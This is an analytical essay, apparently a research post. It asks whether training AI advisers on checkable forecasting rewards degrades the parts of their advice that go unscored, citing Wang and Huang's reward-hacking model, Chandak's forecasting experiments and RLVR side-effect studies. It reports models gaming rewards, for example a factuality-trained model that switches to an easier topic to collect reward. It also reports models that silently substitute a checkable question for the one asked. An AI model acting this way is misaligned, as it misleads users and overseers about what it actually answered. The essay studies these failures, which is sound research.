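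## What happens to the parts of advice that earn no reward

Because of the filters and the short training window, trainers can reward only a small part of most advice. In the sanctions example, that part is the forecast of the vote in parliament. Training on the vote might worsen the unscored parts, such as the weighing of hardship against deterrence or the idea of a water treaty. It might also improve them, if forecasting skills help with the rest of the advice.

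### Two general predictions

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected machine learning to increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and thought this could cause a slow catastrophe. In the comments, he imagined AI systems that choose actions by predicting how people would rate a video of the results. He thought such systems might well avoid killing anyone, but that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong.

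Training on outcomes removes one weakness of the video, because the result of a vote does not depend on how it looks to a rater. But training may still improve whatever is measured and neglect the rest.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which appeared on the same forum at the end of the 2010s, raised three objections without calling any of them decisive. One, drawn from history, is that people who apply a new method to the wrong problem usually notice and stop. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of optimisation problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan had 200 bouillon cubes a day, and in the end he chose a diet by common sense.

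An omission from advice is harder to notice than 500 gallons of vinegar. A head of government who receives a precise forecast of the vote but no mention of a treaty has no reason to think anything is missing.

The critique also found no sign of the predicted harm, even though companies already used machine learning widely. That was a fair point at the time, but the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users and was trained with a reward for their clicks, may be a later example of that harm.

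The remaining objection is that ease of measurement may matter no more than other limits on machine learning. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures, far too few to train on. The five-year question about the neighbour's defence budget has the same problem. More data would eventually help with that question, but no amount of data would settle what deterrence is worth.

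A more optimistic prediction is verifier's law, which the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. It states that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task. Wei lists five properties that make this training easier: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

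A forecast of the vote has most of these properties. Everyone accepts the result, a program can score thousands of forecasts at once after the events, and the Brier score can rank them. But the check is noisy, since a single result is weak evidence of whether 70 per cent was a good forecast. A judgment about how much deterrence is worth lacks the first property, because two ministers may not agree on what a good answer would be.

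Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. He points out that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark lacking most of the properties that make checking easy would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because AI might have improved just as much at hard-to-check tasks without a popular benchmark to measure it.

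Verifier's law predicts only that the unscored parts of advice will improve more slowly than the scored parts. An older model from economics gives reason to expect the unscored parts to get worse.

### The multitask model

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employee who has several tasks, some hard to measure. If pay depends on the easily measured tasks, the employee shifts effort to them from the others. For example, a teacher whose bonus depends on test scores has a reason to spend more lessons on test practice and fewer on discussion.

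*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI, with the designer as the employer and the AI system as the employee. The quality of an answer has several parts, but the evaluation covers only some of them. The system has a fixed amount of effort, such as the computation it can use for one answer, and each extra unit of effort on a part improves it less than the one before.

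Each part has a true weight w, which is how much the designer values it. A scored part also has a reward weight r. The symbol λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, stands for how far the reward drives the system's behaviour, and the rest of the behaviour follows the designer's true weights. The system then divides its effort as if each part had this effective weight:

- λr + (1 − λ)w for a scored part;
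- (1 − λ)w for an unscored part.

Wang and Huang claim only that an AI system's behaviour fits the formula, not that the system really calculates in this way. They suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

Suppose an adviser's work has two parts: forecasts, with a true weight of 0.4, and framing and values, with a true weight of 0.6. The reward weight is 1 for forecasts and 0 for framing and values, and λ is 0.5. Total effort is 1, and the quality of each part is the square root of the effort e put into it.

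Effort is best divided when moving a little of it from one part to the other would gain nothing. A little more effort on a part adds value at a rate of its weight divided by 2√e, where e is the effort spent on that part, so the best division makes e proportional to the square of the weight. The true weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give a ratio of 0.16 to 0.36, while the effective weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.49 to 0.09.

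| | Forecasts | Framing and values |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ideal share of effort | 31% | 69% |
| Quality with ideal effort | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Effective weight after training | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Share of effort after training | 84% | 16% |
| Quality after training | 0.92 | 0.39 |

The value of the advice is the sum of each part's quality times its true weight. It falls from 0.72 to 0.60, a loss of about a sixth. Anyone who tested only the forecasts would see their quality rise from 0.55 to 0.92 and conclude that training had worked very well.

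The loss depends heavily on λ. If the reward drove only a tenth of the adviser's behaviour, 58 per cent of the effort would still go to framing and the value would be 0.716, almost the same as the ideal. Weakening the reward is therefore one of the proposed fixes.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang measure the effect on each part with a distortion index, the part's effective weight divided by its true weight. In the example, the index is 1.75 for forecasts and 0.5 for framing. Every unscored part has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest possible. They prove that, under their assumptions, an unscored part never gets more effort than it should.

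Wang and Huang also state that a scored part gets too little effort if its reward weight is below its true weight. This is not always true. If the reward weight on forecasts in the example is 0.2 instead of 1, both effective weights are 0.3 and the effort divides evenly. The index for forecasts is then 0.75, which according to Wang and Huang means too little effort, yet forecasts get 50 per cent of the effort when they should get 31. Whether a part gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. When the reward covers only forecasts, any positive reward pulls effort away from framing.

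Wang and Huang say a developer can compute the index before releasing a system. For a reward based on outcomes, the reward weights are easy to find, since the weight on framing is zero by design. The true weights are harder to find, and Wang and Huang suggest asking experts or running user studies. But experts could easily disagree about how much the framing of the sanctions question matters compared with a good forecast of the vote.

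Wang and Huang also use the model to explain sycophancy in approval training. If raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward gives too much weight to user satisfaction, so the system puts too much effort into pleasing users. But raters read the whole answer, so a good framing of the problem can earn some approval, whereas it earns nothing if the reward comes only from forecasts.

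Scoring the advice as a whole, for instance by whether the decision turned out well, would remove the distortion if the score depended on every part in proportion to its true weight. Wang and Huang respond to a similar suggestion by saying that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback. Their own formula does not support this reply, because with such a score the effective weights would equal the true weights. The practical difficulty is finding one. Whether a neighbour invades depends on many things besides the quality of one adviser's framing, and no outcome shows how much hardship was worth bearing.

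Wang and Huang expect the distortion to grow as AI systems gain tools, because tools interact. If every pair of tools matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 20 create at least 210. A developer who runs five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 100 of the 210. They predict that the same model will do worse on unscored parts when it has more tools. They list controlled experiments on their predictions as future work.

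### Where an adviser differs from an employee

The example assumes that the adviser has a fixed amount of effort and that work on forecasts does not improve framing. Both assumptions are doubtful for a language model.

Training can make an adviser more capable overall, which is equivalent to a larger effort budget in the model. If training raised the adviser's total effort by 43 per cent, the advice would be worth as much as before, even with only 16 per cent of the effort going to framing. Framing would return to its earlier level only if total effort grew about four and a half times.

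Shared skills change the result more. A forecaster who studies the neighbour's politics to predict a troop movement may also learn about the water dispute. Suppose that half of the effort spent on forecasts also counts towards framing, so that the quality of framing is the square root of the sum of its own effort and half the forecasting effort. With the original division of effort, 31 per cent on forecasts and 69 per cent on framing, the advice would be worth 0.77. After training, the adviser would put all its effort into forecasts, and the advice would be worth 0.82, almost exactly the maximum for any division. The advice as a whole would improve, although the quality of framing would fall from 0.92 to 0.71.

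Wang and Huang acknowledge that related skills weaken the distortion but say that some of it remains unless the skills overlap perfectly. That is true here, but the remaining loss compared with the ideal is only 0.0004. The strength of their argument therefore depends on how much the skills overlap, which probably differs between parts of the advice. Finding the water dispute draws on the same knowledge as forecasting the neighbour's next move, while weighing fuel prices against security draws on much less of it.

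The bigger difference from an employee is that a language model does not divide up its effort. Training adjusts its parameters to make the words of above-average answers more likely. If the training requests are only for forecasts, as in the forecasting experiments, the model never writes a passage about framing, so the reward does not push its framing in any direction. The framing can still change, because the same parameters produce both kinds of text.

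Trainers could instead ask for a full page of advice and reward the whole page according to the one forecast in it. The algorithm would then adjust the passage on values too. If that passage didn't affect the forecast, good and bad versions of it would appear equally often with good forecasts. The adjustments would cancel out on average but not in every batch, so the passage would drift at random. If the passage did affect the forecast, training would favor versions that came with better forecasts. For example, an answer that spent most of its length on the treaty would leave less room to work out the vote, so training would make such answers rarer.

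Length and format can matter in this way even when the subject does not. Chandak and colleagues capped each answer at 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and subtracted a point when a program could not extract an answer or a probability. An adviser trained this way would lose that point if it replied that the question was the wrong one to ask. Chandak and colleagues also added a small penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, which should limit drift in both the scored and unscored parts of its answers.

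The fixed budget in the multitask model may describe the developers better than the adviser. Chandak and colleagues estimate that they used about 20,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one specialised chip), of which the final training run took about 1,000. Much of the rest went on testing variants and keeping those that scored best. Developers who choose between versions of an adviser by forecasting score will spend their time and computing power on forecasts, whatever effect the training algorithm has on the other parts of its advice.

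### Evidence that forecasting skills carry over

The most encouraging result is that Chandak and colleagues' forecaster also became better calibrated on questions that have nothing to do with forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Chandak and colleagues tested theirs, without giving it any news articles, on one set of short factual questions and two sets that test reasoning across academic subjects, and calibration improved on all three. They suggest using the gain to reduce made-up answers, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a probability below 10 per cent.

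This is evidence of shared skill, since the reward covered only forecasts. But all three tests have answer keys, and the habit of matching confidence to accuracy carried over from one kind of checkable question to another. Framing and value judgements are less like forecasts than these tests are.

Other results from the same work suggest that skills can carry over little, even between two kinds of forecasting question. Chandak and colleagues trained the same model on 20,000 open-ended questions, 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, or 10,000 of each, then scored it on new open-ended questions. A correct answer with stated probability q earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q², so a model that gives every answer a probability of 0 scores 0.

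| Training questions | Score on open-ended questions |
|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| Yes-or-no only | 0.004 |
| Half of each | 0.065 |
| Open-ended only | 0.086 |

Training on yes-or-no questions hardly improved the model's answers to open-ended ones, although both reward knowledge of world events and honest probabilities. The model may also have remembered the answers to some of the older Manifold questions, which would have reduced how much it could learn from them.

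Accuracy improved unevenly even on the kind of questions the model had trained on. On 207 questions from the *Guardian*, the final model's accuracy on world news rose from 21.7 to 33.3 per cent, while its accuracy on sport outside football stayed at 43.2 per cent. Only 20 of the questions were about world news, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

### What happens to confidence when the reward ignores it

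The closest thing to a test of the multitask model is a comparison by Chandak and colleagues, who trained the same model on the same questions with three rewards. The first gave a point for a correct answer and ignored the stated probability. The second was the score described above, which depends on both the answer and the probability. The third was the sum of the first two.

When the reward ignored the probability, the model's accuracy improved but its probabilities were poor. Its average score was negative, lower than a model would get by always reporting zero confidence. Chandak and colleagues conclude that rewarding accuracy alone hurts calibration. As the multitask model predicts, the unscored part of the forecast suffered while the scored part improved. However, confidence is closely related to accuracy, and training towards one answer may directly raise the model's confidence in it,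 whereas framing is not tied to forecasting in this way.

The reward based only on the probability score had a different side effect. In about 40 per cent of cases, the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero. If the model makes a guess that has a 10 per cent chance of being right and reports that probability, it earns 0.19 one time in ten and loses 0.01 the other nine times, an average of 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero earns 0, so searching for a better guess adds almost nothing to the reward on hard questions.

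Adding a point for accuracy raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 per cent. The model became more accurate, and its probability score on these questions was as good as before. The change was easy to make because trainers could check whether a guess was right. A guess at why the neighbour is moving troops would be just as valuable to the head of government, but trainers could not easily add a point for it.

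### Side effects of other checkable rewards

Training models to forecast is a small part of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics or coding. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines how this training affects other behaviour. The paper tests models on factual questions before and after the training, and compares how many questions they left unanswered, their accuracy on the questions that all models of a given size attempted, and their calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

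| Model | Unanswered questions | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1,136 → 103 | 12.5% → 10.0% | 0.598 → 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2,492 → 63 | 17.4% → 17.1% | 0.591 → 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 480 → 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% | 0.496 → 0.317 |

All three trained models left far fewer questions unanswered, probably because a wrong answer earns the same reward as admitting ignorance, so guessing carries no penalty. The Qwen models answered many more questions, but their accuracy on the shared questions did not improve and their calibration got worse. DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures, so training does not always cause this damage.

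Checkable rewards may not be the direct cause either. Tu and colleagues also tested Qwen models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, without any reward. The 14-billion-parameter version left 102 questions unanswered and had an accuracy of 10.5 per cent, almost the same as its reward-trained counterpart. Imitation could have passed on habits that DeepSeek-R1 had picked up from its own rewards, so the comparison doesn't rule out rewards as an indirect cause. Tu and colleagues say similar side effects follow from other kinds of training.

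An adviser trained on forecasts with a proper scoring rule would not necessarily become overconfident in this way, because the rule penalises confident errors. The forecaster that kept answering "Unknown" erred in the opposite direction. In both cases the side effect matches the behaviour that the reward penalised lightly, which was guessing for the models in the table and withholding a guess for the forecaster.

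Tu and colleagues also review studies of how well models follow instructions, with mixed results. Several found that models became worse at keeping to a requested format or constraint after training that concentrated on long reasoning or on checkable final answers. Another study tested models on 58 constraints unlike those in training. Models tended to learn a small set of checkable constraints too narrowly, but training with verifiable rewards still improved how well they handled new ones. The constraints in that study were themselves checkable.

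### Rewards that sound reasoning does not have to earn

The reasoning behind a forecast also earns no reward, because the reward depends only on the final probability. This matters less in mathematics and coding. Lee and colleagues argue that a model can hardly get the right answer to a hard problem without sound intermediate steps, whereas a forecaster that happens to be on the correct side can raise its reward just by moving its probability towards 0 or 100 per cent, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

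That gain disappears over many different questions, but it can persist when the model sees the same questions repeatedly, because the model can learn how each one turned out instead of how to reason about it. If an event with a 70 per cent chance happened, a model that learns to answer 100 per cent gets a perfect score every time the question comes up, but is badly overconfident about the next event of the same kind. Lee and colleagues see this as one reason a forecaster might stop getting better at searching for evidence and reasoning about it.

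This argument comes from a position paper, not an experiment, and the forecasters trained so far have often improved on new questions. Chandak and colleagues went through their training questions five times and still found large gains on later events. But their examples show that unsound reasoning can survive training. One question asked when New York City's election board would certify the results of the 24 June 2025 Democratic mayoral primary. The trained model wrote that certification usually takes two to six weeks, then guessed 15 August, more than seven weeks after the vote. The correct date, 15 July, was within the model's stated range. The model lost 0.04 points for the mistake because it had given its guess a probability of only 20 per cent.

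A reader could have learned from the probability alone that the date was uncertain, but would have been misled by relying on the explanation. An adviser's explanation is often more useful than its probability, because the head of government has to defend the decision to other people and may need to revise it when circumstances change. Lee and colleagues mention that earlier forecasting work by Turtel and colleagues penalised a model for using Chinese in its reasoning about English questions, which the researchers took as a sign of poor reasoning. Lee and colleagues also suggest having another language model grade the reasoning. Both methods score a part of the answer that would otherwise go unscored, but they rely on a judge's opinion instead of an outcome.

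Training on checkable rewards might also make a model less likely to suggest something unusual. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that it can narrow the range of a model's answers to those the model already tended to give. They also cite work in which longer training, with measures to keep the model from drifting too far, produced solutions that the original model did not reach even with repeated sampling. Most of this evidence comes from tasks such as mathematics and coding. If the same narrowing occurred in advice, a request about sanctions would mostly produce answers about sanctions, and a proposal for a water treaty would be among the first ideas to disappear.

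Neither Chandak and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues measured how well a model frames a problem before and after training. Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Framing is also hard to grade, so both the reward and most tests leave it out, and an adviser could get worse at it without any of its scores falling.

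## Whether models learn to recast political questions into checkable ones

An adviser that neglects framing may still answer the user's question. Outcome-scored training might also teach a model to answer a different, more checkable question if doing so earns more reward.

Political questions can be recast as checkable ones in three ways. The people who build the training tasks may do it, as in the FutureSearch prompt that suggested replacing a question about war over Taiwan with a count of missiles. The model may do it openly, for example by replying that it cannot tell whether sanctions would deter the neighbour but can estimate whether parliament will pass the bill. Or the model may do it without saying so, by writing confidently about the vote and leaving the reader to take this as an answer about deterrence.

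When people silently replace one question with another, psychologists call it attribute substitution. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described it in 2002 as answering a complicated question with a simpler, related one. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) gives the example of a professor who is asked how likely a candidate is to get tenure and instead answers how impressive the candidate's job talk was.

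Other researchers can read a designer's recast question and object to it. If an AI adviser recasts a question openly, a head of government can insist on the original. Silent recasting is the most dangerous kind because the reader may not notice it.

### When recasting earns a reward

In the forecasting experiments so far, models get no reward for recasting questions. Chandak and colleagues fixed every question in advance and told the grading model to match replies strictly with the recorded answer, allowing for little more than differences in capitalization and common aliases. If the question is who will become prime minister of Ukraine, the reply "a member of the governing party" should count as wrong even if it is true. The researchers' manual checks found the grading accurate in at least 95 per cent of cases, so a vague reply might occasionally be marked correct, but probably too rarely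 for models to benefit from vagueness.

Ye and colleagues left the model even less room to recast the question. They fixed the question, the possible outcomes and the forecast dates, and the model had to give a probability for each outcome. The model chose its own searches, so it could have used them to research an easier, related event. But they prove that, if no information about the outcome leaks, the model can do worse than the best possible forecast only by missing relevant evidence or by reporting probabilities that do not match the evidence it found. So research on an easier event helps only if it also bears on the question they set.

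An adviser writing a page of advice is in a different position, because it decides which claims to make. The score that Chandak and colleagues used, 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer with stated probability q and −q² for a wrong one, shows what would happen if trainers applied it to such a page. If a claim really has probability p, its average score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)².

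The last term is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true belief, and an honest claim scores p² on average. Like any proper score, this one rewards honesty about whichever claim the model makes, but not the choice of a useful claim. A claim that is 95 per cent likely scores 0.90 on average and one that is 40 per cent likely scores 0.16, even if the reader needs the second.

Suppose the head of government asks whether to impose sanctions, and the adviser can build its reply around any one of four claims. The probabilities are invented for this example, in which the adviser reports them honestly.

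| Claim | Probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's foreign ministry will condemn the sanctions within a week | 95% | 0.90 |
| Parliament will pass the bill by the end of next month | 80% | 0.64 |
| The neighbour will retaliate first with something other than a cut in gas exports | 60% | 0.36 |
| The neighbour will retaliate first by cutting gas exports | 40% | 0.16 |

The gas claim matters most to a government worried about fuel prices, but it scores lowest. Reversing it more than doubles the score but makes the claim nearly useless, since "something other than gas" could mean anything from expelling diplomats to an invasion. If research raised the adviser's confidence in the gas claim from 40 to 60 per cent, the claim would still score only 0.36, whereas the condemnation is almost certain without any research.

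Suppose that in one training step the model writes four replies, two built on the condemnation and two on the gas claim. On average, the condemnation replies score 0.37 above the group's mean and the gas replies 0.37 below it, so the update makes condemnation replies more common. With the extra point that Chandak and colleagues gave for a correct answer, an honest claim would earn p + p² on average, which is 1.85 for the condemnation and 0.56 for the gas claim. This would strengthen the effect by widening the gap between them from 0.74 to 1.29. The extra point encouraged guesses at hard questions when the researchers chose the questions, but if the model chose them, it would encourage easy claims.

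Real advice contains many claims, so trainers would also have to decide how to combine the scores. If they averaged them, adding the gas claim to a page that contained only the condemnation would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.53. If they added them up, the gas claim would raise the total to 1.06, so the adviser would have no reason to leave it out if there was room. But on a page of limited length, another safe claim would still add more than five times as much to the total. The ordinary Brier score, used as a reward, gives an honest forecast −p(1 − p) on average, which is never above zero, so if trainers added up these scores, the adviser would do best by making no claims.

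The incentive is similar if the adviser writes its own questions and earns rewards for forecasting them. It would do best with questions whose answers it already knew.

None of these rewards distinguishes between a model that says it has recast the question and one that doesn't. A sentence admitting that the vote is not what the user asked about makes no forecast, so it earns no reward, and when length is limited it takes space from claims that do. Approval training might even penalise the admission, because raters who read it learn that the question went unanswered, while raters who read only a confident passage about the vote may not notice.

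### Human forecasters who choose their questions

People on forecasting websites already face this incentive. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) analyses scoring on sites that let participants choose their questions. Suppose a site ranks people by their average Brier score, where lower is better, and a forecaster's average is 0.09. An honest forecast of probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is above 0.09 for any p between 10 and 90 per cent. The forecaster should therefore skip every question in that range, even when they know the exact probability. A forecast between 30 and 70 per cent is certain to worsen the average, because it scores more than 0.3², or 0.09, even if the likelier outcome occurs.

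Some sites use a relative score, the forecaster's Brier score minus that of the crowd. This could reverse the order of the sanctions claims. Everyone expects the foreign ministry to condemn the sanctions, so a forecast of 95 per cent matches the crowd's and gains nothing. If the crowd gives the gas cut 20 per cent and the adviser has good reason to say 40 per cent, the adviser gains (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04 on average.

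Averaging relative scores still gives forecasters a reason to skip some questions. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question where the crowd says 5 per cent and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen. By their calculation, a forecast of zero improves on the crowd by only 0.00125. Good forecasters improve on it by about 0.05 or more on average, so answering would lower their average. The problem disappears if the site adds up relative scores instead, because every improvement then raises the total.

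Adding up scores across questions rewards people for copying the crowd. Suppose one participant forecasts 20 per cent and another 60 per cent. If the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.40 (lower is better), while a newcomer who enters the midpoint, 40 per cent, scores 0.36. If it does not happen, they average 0.20 and the newcomer scores 0.16. The newcomer beats their average by 0.04 either way without knowing anything about the subject. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of the top ten forecasters on the leaderboard of Metaculus, whose points also reward answering many questions, had done worse per question than the community prediction. An adviser with such a reward would have a reason to repeat conventional wisdom on every topic it could fit in its answer.

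These results cover only what the scores reward, and the evidence on how people behave is mixed. Sempere and Lawsen cite Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to help, and object that this teaches people to look for easier questions when society needs answers to particular ones. Some forecasters reply that they look for questions where they know more than their rivals, which are not necessarily easy. For instance, if a tournament gives participants the group's median score on any question they skip, choosing easy questions gains them little, because they improve their standing only where they beat the median.

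Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones. This is evidence against the idea that people get good scores mainly by skipping questions, but it doesn't show how hard the questions they answered were. Raw scores don't reflect difficulty either. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a given probability earns the same score whether it concerns a game between the best and worst teams in a league or one between two equal teams. Its method borrows from educational testing theory, which estimates a student's ability while allowing for the difficulty of each test item.

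A forecasting site also records which questions each person skipped. Advice comes with no such record, so readers would notice that an adviser had avoided a claim only if they thought of it themselves.

### Models that choose which facts to state

Language models face a similar choice when trainers reward long answers for being factually correct. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write such answers. Software split each answer into separate claims and checked them against web search results. An answer with T claims, F of them supported, earned a reward of F/(T + 1). The questions were factual rather than political, and the rewards depended on existing documents rather than later events. But the model chose which claims to make, as it would when writing a page of advice, and its reward depended only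 on whether those claims were supported.

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then offered to explain immigration law instead and gave many correct facts about it. The reward favors this strategy, since a biography with ten claims, five of them correct, would earn 5/11, or 0.45, while thirty correct statements about the law would earn 30/31, or 0.97. The model recast the question openly by announcing the change of subject, but the user still learned almost nothing about Wildes.

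Chen and colleagues then compared several rewards on six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged each new model's answers against the original model's, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no change in overall quality.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Judge preferred the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before this training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of claims with support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
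| The same, plus a bonus for more supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share of claims with support, plus a reward for relevance and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The bonus for more supported claims made the answers more accurate and detailed, but the judge liked them least. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were true but less pertinent to the question. The multitask model would predict this, because relevance was the part of the answer that was not rewarded.

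The drift was moderate, though. Even when the reward ignored relevance, the judge preferred the new answers more than a third of the time. Adding a small reward for relevance corrected the drift but lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Another language model compared each answer with one from the original model, and the new answer earned the reward if it was judged better. This is close to approval training with a model as the rater, so it brings back the kind of judgement that outcome-scored training was meant to replace. It probably works well for a biography, where almost any reader can see that immigration law is irrelevant. Judges of political advice might disagree about whether the vote in parliament is relevant to a question about deterrence.

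The study also did not have people check its results. The judge rated overall quality, so some of the change in its preferences may reflect style rather than relevance.

A judge that rewards informative answers doesn't always stop a model from saying too little. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. The researchers added a reward for answers that a judge, told to ignore accuracy, found more informative than those the model gave before training. The number of claims hardly rose. The researchers suspect that the judge still preferred the short answers because the older, longer ones contained so many invented facts.

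### When designers turn open questions into multiple choice

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues at Baidu (2025) deliberately recast open-ended questions so they could train a model on tasks without an answer key, such as creative writing. They took about 20,000 requests, each with two answers that earlier datasets had labelled as better and worse. They showed the model both answers in random order and asked it to pick the better one, so that a simple program could check its choice. They dropped the easy cases, where the model already chose correctly more than 85 per cent of the time.

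The baseline was ordinary training, in which a reward model scored the model's own free-form answers. The measure was the average score on seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction following.

| Model | Before training | Reward-model training | Multiple-choice training | Gain over reward-model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 | 3.29 |
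| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 | 0.50 |

The first model gained 1.75 points when trained on a narrower set of requests. The 3.29-point average gain also mixes benchmarks with very different scales. Almost half of it came from AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41, while scores on the two tests of following instructions rose by about 1.3 points each. Still, the first model improved on all seven benchmarks, so practice on a checkable version of a task can carry over to the open version. In Chandak and colleagues' experiment on yes-or-no questions, however, almost nothing carried over to open-ended forecasts.

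Training on multiple-choice questions alone made the model's responses very short, and they stayed that way. Zhang and colleagues therefore mixed in ordinary reward-model training, using 5 per cent of a set of free-form requests and a weight of 0.1. All the gains in the table include this correction. The response lengths they plotted came from the training tasks, where a single letter is a complete answer, so the plot doesn't show how short the model's replies to open requests became. They left better remedies to future work.

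The answer key in these tasks recorded which of two answers a person or another model had preferred. In a multiple-choice version of the sanctions question, the model would choose between two pieces of advice and earn a point for picking the one an annotator preferred. A program could check the choice instantly, but the reward would still depend on approval, not on whether sanctions work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the options can carry cultural or personal biases.

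### Recasting out of habit

A model might also recast questions without being rewarded for it, because it has practised one kind of problem so often. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes tests of models such as Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3 on well-known mathematics problems and puzzles with small changes. One was the puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence, which asks how many rabbits there will be if each pair keeps breeding, changed so that some rabbits were permanently infertile. A model altered this to "temporarily infertile" and solved the original puzzle. In another test, the instructions stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but the model treated this as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

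This is silent recasting, because the reply reads as an answer to the question the user asked. The model also overrode conditions it had understood. These models had trained heavily on problems with checkable answers, but the puzzles alone don't show that this training caused the habit. The replacement problems were more familiar than the originals but no easier to check. Newer models may also handle the puzzles better.

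An adviser trained on tens of thousands of forecasting questions would be used to questions with checkable answers. If someone asked it whether sanctions are wise, it might treat that as a question about whether the sanctions bill will pass. Fixing the questions during training removes the reward for recasting them, but it wouldn't prevent this. Forecasting experiments could therefore produce models that recast questions when people ask for advice.

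### A test of recasting in political advice

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to test whether outcome-scored training makes a model recast political questions into checkable ones. Such an experiment would compare four versions of one base model. One would receive no further training, one would receive approval training, and two would receive outcome-scored training. Of those two, one would forecast set questions, as in the existing experiments, and the other would write free-form advice and earn rewards for whichever of its claims later resolved. If only the incentive matters, only the version that chose its own claims should recast more often. If habit matters, the version trained on set questions should recast more often too.

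All four versions would then answer the same few hundred political questions, most of them with no resolvable answer. Raters would not know which version wrote which reply. The first rater would see only the reply and write down the question it seemed to answer. A second would compare this with the original question, note whether the reply admitted any difference, and score how relevant the reply was to the decision. Using separate raters matters because someone who has just read the original question may mistake a reply about something else for an answer to it.

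Some questions could reveal recasting without any rater. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, in this way. One prompt asked for a program that added its inputs but told the model to name it "product_plus_2", so the output would show whether Codex had followed the description or the name. A political version would need questions where the easy answer differs from the right one. Suppose parliament is almost certain to pass a sanctions bill, but similar sanctions have rarely worked. If the model is asked whether the sanctions will succeed and confidently says "yes", that suggests it has answered the question about the vote.

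The experiment would not need to be large. If the untrained version silently recast 10 per cent of questions and a trained version 20 per cent, about 200 questions per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent would take nearly 700 questions per version.

Training the version that chooses its own claims takes the most work, because someone has to resolve whatever claims it makes. A smaller test of the habit explanation is possible now, because Chandak and colleagues have released their trained forecaster, and the Qwen3 model they started from is also public. Both models could answer the same political questions. The forecaster did not choose its questions in training, so if it recast political questions into checkable ones more often than the Qwen3 model did, that would point to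 habit.

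## Value judgments, framing and hedging

Even an adviser that never recasts a question has to handle the parts of it that can't be scored against any outcome. In the sanctions example, these are what the neighbour would have done without sanctions (c), how much hardship deterrence is worth (d), and whether sanctions are the right question (e). The five-year forecast of the defence budget will eventually resolve, but these three never will, each for a different reason.

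### Why these parts never resolve

Nobody can observe how the option a government rejected would have turned out. *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson's short manifesto for governing with the help of betting markets, describes how people can still bet on it. One market estimates how the country will fare if it adopts a policy, and another estimates how it will fare if it does not. Once the government decides, the bets on the rejected option are called off, so only the other market's estimate can be checked against what happens.

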